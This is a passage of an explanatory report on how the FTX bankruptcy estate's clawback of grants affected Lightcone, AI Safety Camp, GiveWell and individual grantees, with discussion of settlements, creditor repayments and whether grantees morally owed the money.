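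The October grant gave CFAR its most promising defense. The estate itself alleged that the $1.5 million came from an account held by FTX Foundation, a defendant in the suit that was not one of the bankrupt companies. The estate could reply that CFAR was a subsequent transferee of money from FTX or Alameda, but it would first have had to undo the payment into the Foundation.

The argument was much weaker for the deposit, because North Dimension, which had paid it, was one of the companies suing. The better defence there was that Lightcone had never received the money, which is a question of fact and would probably have needed evidence.

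The case was over by about the start of December 2024. Habryka mentioned no ruling when he described the settlement, and it is unclear whether Judge John Dorsey decided the motion before the parties settled. If he did not, the suit left other grantees without a ruling on the Foundation defence that they could use.

### What the settlement cost

Lightcone paid the estate $1.7 million, Habryka (2024) wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal for donations. Habryka called this "around half" of what FTX had given, though it was about 44 per cent of the $3.9 million in grants. Legal fees were another 15 per cent, or roughly $600,000, for a total of about $2.3 million.

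Lightcone spent about $1.6 million less than it would have by repaying the grants in full. The estate got about twice what it had turned down, before paying its own lawyers. The settlement is little evidence of who would have won, because a creditor might accept 44 per cent either on a strong claim against a charity that has no more to give or on a doubtful claim against a charity that can't afford a trial.

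Lightcone did not have the $1.7 million for its settlement, so Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation supplied it, partly as an advance on later donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of each grant that SFF's process recommends he make to Lightcone, until he has withheld $1.29 million. That would take $2.58 million in recommended grants. The remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift. Habryka explained that the amount to be withheld was lower than $1.7 million because of complications in the settlement talks, and that Tallinn thought the lower figure fairer.

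Tallinn may also have had a financial reason to help, because a large judgment could have forced Lightcone to sell the hotel or stop paying interest on the loan from his company.

Lightcone cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million in 2023, before the estate sued. Its income fell mostly because it lost two funders. The Future Fund no longer existed, and Good Ventures, which pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Speaking "extremely roughly", Habryka estimated that Lightcone had lost two-thirds of its 2022 funding with those two, and that the clawback, through deductions from SFF's grants, would take another sixth, or half of what remained.

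Lightcone kept operating in 2023 because of large gifts from individuals, including $1 million each from the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. In late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next twelve months. Lightcone had postponed one of its annual interest payments, so $2 million of that was for two payments of $1 million each.

Defending the suit also took most of Habryka's energy for a year, and he put off a plan to build a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. While the estate was suing Lightcone, any new project Lightcone housed would have shared its legal troubles.

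The appeal raised just over $2 million, and further grants in 2025 let Lightcone make the postponed interest payment without borrowing. It then sought $2 million for 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) showed $1,457,155 raised.

Lightcone was still paying for the settlement during that campaign. It had applied for SFF to match other donors at 25 cents per dollar, on up to $2.6 million in donations, but SFF offered only 12.5 cents because of the advance. Using the whole match would have taken another $325,000 off the $1.29 million, and Habryka expected that to nearly end the deductions.

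## What did the uncertainty cost, and did grantees owe the money?

Once the estate sued, Lightcone at least knew what it was accused of owing. Most grantees spent the two years after the collapse not knowing whether the estate would try to recover their grants, and some also never received money that FTX had promised them.

Those broken promises totaled about $90 million, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in FA Magazine's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. The Future Fund had reported awards of $132 million by June 2022, so much of that money may never have been paid. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 award. FTX collapsed before the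 money came. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left the next day.

One student in the United States, who had already received more than $150,000, was trying to return the money and could not discuss the process. Based on online groups, the student believed that hundreds of university students held between $10,000 and $50,000 each. That estimate is probably too high, since by June the fund had listed only 119 awards below $50,000 across all types of recipients.

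In February 2023 FTX asked for its payments back by the end of the month and threatened legal action. By April, Mark Felger, a lawyer at Cozen O'Connor, had heard from about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand letter. He told Howcroft that many were "going to sit tight for now".

### Frozen money

Waiting to see whether the estate would reclaim grants hurt grantees who needed the money. AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which newcomers try out AI safety research in teams, froze $255,000 after the collapse in case the estate asked for it. Its organisers, Remmelt and Linda, wrote in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that in June 2023 they had to freeze a year's pay for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Remmelt and Linda ran the next camp as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but could spend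 it only on participants' stipends.

AI Safety Camp budgeted $58,000 for a bare-bones camp, so the frozen $255,000 would have paid for four. Another difficulty was that an evaluator who had assessed the organizers for two other funders was not very interested in most of their projects. It is unclear what became of the $255,000, but when AI Safety Camp raised money for its eleventh edition in 2025, it counted only about $21,000 of surplus from past camps.

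GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, had a larger bill and more money to pay it. It had received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another nonprofit, New Ventures Fund, and had passed all of it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that the two organisations each repay half, less their legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, which implies that it deducted $125,000 for costs. In return, the charities were protected from clawbacks.

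Individuals had smaller sums at stake and less help. The timing of a repayment could also affect their taxes. A commenter on *Process for returning FTX funds announced* said that an American whose grant counted as self-employment income might owe Social Security and Medicare tax on it for 2022, then get no credit for repaying it in a later year. The commenter was unsure of this and suggested asking a tax lawyer, which would be another expense.

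Nobody seems to have surveyed grantees, so the evidence on how common such troubles were is anecdotal, and legal advice made the anecdotes scarcer. In *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 post for affected grantees, Open Philanthropy's legal team urged readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments. This was sensible, but it gave grantees a reason not to describe their situation in public, especially those with the most to lose.

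### What funders would pay for

Open Philanthropy first helped grantees with *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), in which its managing counsel, Molly, explained the two kinds of clawback within days of the bankruptcy filing. Molly could not advise grantees individually, because Open Philanthropy was the only client, but offered to track the court documents, publish explainers by bankruptcy lawyers and organise further legal support.

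General guidance could not tell grantees much about whether they owed the money. Molly thought the bankruptcy process would "probably ask" people paid in the last 90 days to return some or all of it. According to a commenter's notes from a call, other lawyers considered preference claims "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees. Someone else in the thread explained that both could be right, because a demand letter costs little to send even when the claim behind it is weak.

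On 16 November 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited funding requests from longtermist grantees who had never received their FTX money, and from those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for creditors. Applicants had to meet roughly Open Philanthropy's usual standard, which it was then raising, with some allowance for the value of stability. It warned that a sizeable fraction might not qualify. It had also paused most new longtermist commitments, except urgent ones, and did not lift the pause until 30 January 2023, the day before Kettnaker's deadline.

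Open Philanthropy later reported that the programme spent $753,162 helping individual Future Fund grantees change careers, excluding its grants to affected organisations. AI Safety Camp applied in early 2023 for a grant to cover its FTX funds and was turned down. Remmelt knew of at least one similar organisation that had the same experience. Open Philanthropy also refused to contribute to Lightcone's settlement.

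A reader asked whether it would guarantee some grantees against clawbacks, which might be cheap and would spare people a lot of worry. A staff member replied that it did not expect to offer anything like that. One good reason to refuse was that a public guarantee could have led the estate to pursue small grantees it would otherwise have ignored. Another commenter pointed out that nobody bothers to sue a philosophy student with no money, but the student becomes worth suing once an insurer would pay.

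The same commenter saw a case for a narrower guarantee, under which a funder would cover legal demands in full but only match what a grantee returned voluntarily. Grantees would then have to put some of their own money towards any voluntary return.

Smaller efforts filled some of the gaps. *FTX-collapse-related resources* lists an emergency fund that the organisation Nonlinear announced on 13 November 2022, and a peer-support network that followed the next day.

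### Stolen money and finished work

Many grantees also wanted to know what they owed, regardless of what the estate could recover in court. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, by a writer outside effective altruism with no money in FTX, argued that nobody can condemn stealing for good causes and then keep spending the proceeds on them, so unspent money should go back through the bankruptcy. The writer added that effective altruists would find it much easier to distance themselves from Bankman-Fried if they could show they had returned all the FTX money they still had.

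A harsher critic on the Effective Altruism Forum compared grantees to a passer-by who catches a wallet thrown by a fleeing robber and should return it to its owner, however innocently they got it. This is persuasive about cash still in the bank, but much less so about a researcher who took a year's salary for a year's work and spent it on rent, because that person would be paying the owner out of later earnings.

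It was also unclear at first how much of the money was stolen. One commenter on the outsider's post thought FTX and Alameda had also earned money legitimately, and that the fair amount to return might be only a fifth of each grant. Later evidence has made this harder to defend, because several of the accounts that paid for grants mixed customers' money with the company's. Even if some of the money was earned honestly, a company that cannot repay its depositors owes them that money too, so the stronger defence is that a grant came before FTX was insolvent.

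Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued on 12 November 2022, a day after the bankruptcy filing, that grantees who had done their work had no more duty to repay than the company that sold FTX its electricity or a plumber who had fixed its toilets. Yudkowsky thought people who could no longer do the work might return some of the money once it was clear that customers would get it, but should keep enough to cover a month of job searching. He worried that conscientious people would ruin themselves trying to repay money he believed they did not owe.

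The comparison fails legally because FTX received the electricity but not most of the research. It is stronger morally, because the researcher gave up time that someone else would have paid for. But the moral argument is stronger for individuals than for organisations. A forum commenter later argued that a cancer charity that receives $500,000 from a fraudster and spends it on cancer research has suffered no obvious loss, because it exists to fund that research. If the charity has other money, it can repay the $500,000 and be about where it would have been without the fraudster. An organisation that hired people or signed a lease because of the grant is in a worse position, closer to the researcher's.

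Yudkowsky did accept one argument for giving the money back, which was that letting good causes keep money stolen to fund them gives others a reason to steal for the same purpose. But he thought struggling grantees could leave it to someone richer to act on that argument.

Yudkowsky was mostly defending grantees who had already spent their money, and the outsider mostly wanted back what was left, so their positions were closer than they looked. They disagreed most sharply about what grantees should do next. The outsider had suggested that grantees write to Ray that they were setting funds aside. Yudkowsky answered in capital letters that this was probably very bad legal advice, and that nobody should follow it unless Open Philanthropy's lawyers recommended it. The outsider conceded that the suggestion was badly worded and that grantees should get legal advice first.

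Writing to the estate was dangerous for a small grantee. A grantee who wrote "we hold $80,000 of misappropriated money" would be telling the estate whom to pursue and how much it could collect, and the estate's lawyers could quote the letter in court. A grantee who couldn't afford a defence might have to accept whatever the estate proposed. But the estate already had a list of FTX's donations, so keeping quiet did not hide the grant. A grantee could also set money aside without writing to anyone. ARC publicly announced that it would set money aside, with little apparent harm, though it could easily afford to repay.

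Deciding how much of a grant was "unspent" also took some judgement. The commenter who had suggested returning a fifth gave the example of an organisation that had $3 million, received $1 million from FTX, and had $2 million left a year later. Either all or none of the FTX money could remain, depending on whether the organisation spent it last or first. The commenter leaned towards counting half the grant as unspent, because the organisation had spent half of the combined $4 million, but noted that doing the same calculation month by month could give a different answer.

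### Full repayment, at 2022 prices

In early 2024 the estate said it expected to repay customers in full, which few people had thought possible when the argument began. The court approved a plan on that basis in October. According to the *Payment Selection Guidance* from the liquidators of FTX Digital, FTX's Bahamian subsidiary, creditors can expect 100 per cent of an accepted claim, plus simple interest at 9 per cent a year from 11 November 2022.

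The FTX Recovery Trust, the estate's successor, announced a payment of about $2.2 billion for 31 March 2026. Finance Magnates' *After Returning Billions Last Year, FTX Starts Another Creditor Payout Round* gives the totals it would bring each group to:

| Creditors | Share of claim repaid |
|---|---|
| Customers of FTX.com, the international exchange | 96% |
| Customers of the US exchange | 100% |
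| General unsecured creditors and digital-asset lenders | 100% |
| Small "convenience" claims | 120% |

The extra 20 per cent on small claims roughly equals the interest that had accrued by February 2025, when payouts began. Creditors with larger claims had apparently received little or no interest by March 2026. FTX Digital Markets' *Notice of Distribution Record Date for the next Distribution* (2026) scheduled another payment to larger creditors in the Bahamian process for 31 July. By then total payouts were approaching $10 billion, according to COIN360, and a separate fund was due to have paid about $95 million to FTX's preferred shareholders.

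Many customers still think they were underpaid, because the plan values their coins at November 2022 prices, when the market was near its bottom. Bankruptcy law generally fixes claims in dollars on the day of filing. A customer with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim for just under $17,000. By 2025 a bitcoin cost about six times as much, so even a customer who was paid 120 per cent of that claim received roughly a fifth of the price of one bitcoin. BingX's *FTX Recovery Trust plans $2.2B fourth creditor payout on March 31, 2026* reported that some creditors still called the recoveries insufficient.

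Customers had still suffered a loss, but a grantee could do less about it by repaying. A returned grant might help the trust finish paying claims and interest. After that, the money could not replace customers' bitcoin, because their claims were for a fixed number of dollars. In 2024 an anonymous member of an organisation that the estate had contacted argued that returned grants would ultimately go towards government fines, and doubted that a judge would see much point in that.

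The prospect of creditors being repaid in full also gave grantees a possible legal argument. Section 550 lets an estate recover a payment only "for the benefit of the estate", and a grantee could argue that the benefit had become very small. But the estate could answer that it had not yet paid its creditors and owed them interest.

### Could a grantee get its money back?

The anonymous writer also thought that many charities had missed a provision in their favour. Under section 502(h) of the Bankruptcy Code, a claim that arises because an estate has recovered a payment counts as if it had arisen before the bankruptcy. Suppose FTX paid a supplier $100,000 for old invoices and the estate recovered the money as a preference. The supplier is owed $100,000 again and can join the other unsecured creditors. Since those creditors had received 100 per cent by March 2026, it would get all its money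 back. If charities could do the same, repaying a grant would achieve little and both sides would have to pay legal fees.

A charity that received a gift has a much weaker claim. Under section 502(h), its claim is subject to the ordinary rules, which disallow any claim that the creditor could not have enforced against the debtor. The supplier can still claim for its unpaid invoices, but the charity was owed nothing before the gift, so it has nothing to claim once the gift is undone. When a commenter raised a similar objection, the anonymous writer replied that Alameda had valued its grantees' work in 2022, so they had given it something in return. But the Code defines value narrowly, and its definition excludes a donor's satisfaction.

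A charity with a binding pledge could argue that returning the money revived the pledge, though the estate could then challenge the pledge. If the pledge came from FTX Foundation, the charity's claim might be against the Foundation rather than the bankrupt companies. A charity that settled may have given up any such claim. It is unclear whether any charity collected on such a claim, but the possibility was worth raising with a lawyer before signing a settlement.

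### After the deadline

For most grantees, the legal risk ended in November 2024, when the estate's deadline to file new avoidance actions passed. The main exceptions were grantees the estate had already sued and anyone whose tolling agreement was still in effect.

A smaller risk remained for money that came through an intermediary. Section 550(f) gives an estate up to a year after a court undoes a payment to sue the later recipients, if the bankruptcy case is still open. If the estate had sued FTX Foundation in time and a court had then undone a payment to it, the estate could in principle still have sued a charity that the Foundation had paid with that money. Suing over a small grant would hardly have been worthwhile.

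Recipients abroad may have to wait longer for certainty if the estate can sue them under their own country's law, though a lawsuit over a small sum seems unlikely. One grantee in New Zealand did not expect to feel entirely certain until a six-year limit there had passed, but doubted that the estate would hire New Zealand lawyers over a modest grant. Another forum user had assumed that only the deadline in the estate's own jurisdiction mattered.

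Once the estate could no longer sue, returning the money was purely a matter of conscience. One person with a small grant gave all of it to global health and poverty charities. A freelance researcher had received $33,000 in the summer of 2022 and still had about $6,000 when FTX collapsed. The researcher at first kept it, as everyone they knew was doing, but could not imagine justifying this to a stranger and decided in 2025 to give it up.

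The researcher's rule was close to Yudkowsky's on money already earned, and stricter on the rest. It let workers keep salary for finished work and money for taxes already due on the grant. The researcher also treated an acquaintance's cost of moving home as already spent, because the acquaintance had quit a job and changed countries on the strength of FTX funding. The leftover $6,000 had not yet paid for anything, and using it for a new project would have given FTX more of the good works it had stolen to fund. The researcher thought others with leftover money should give it up too, unless doing so would cause serious hardship.

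The researcher wrote for months to the address the estate had set up for voluntary returns and got no answer. The researcher planned to give the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks, if a last public appeal failed, because FTX had never shown much interest in American poverty.
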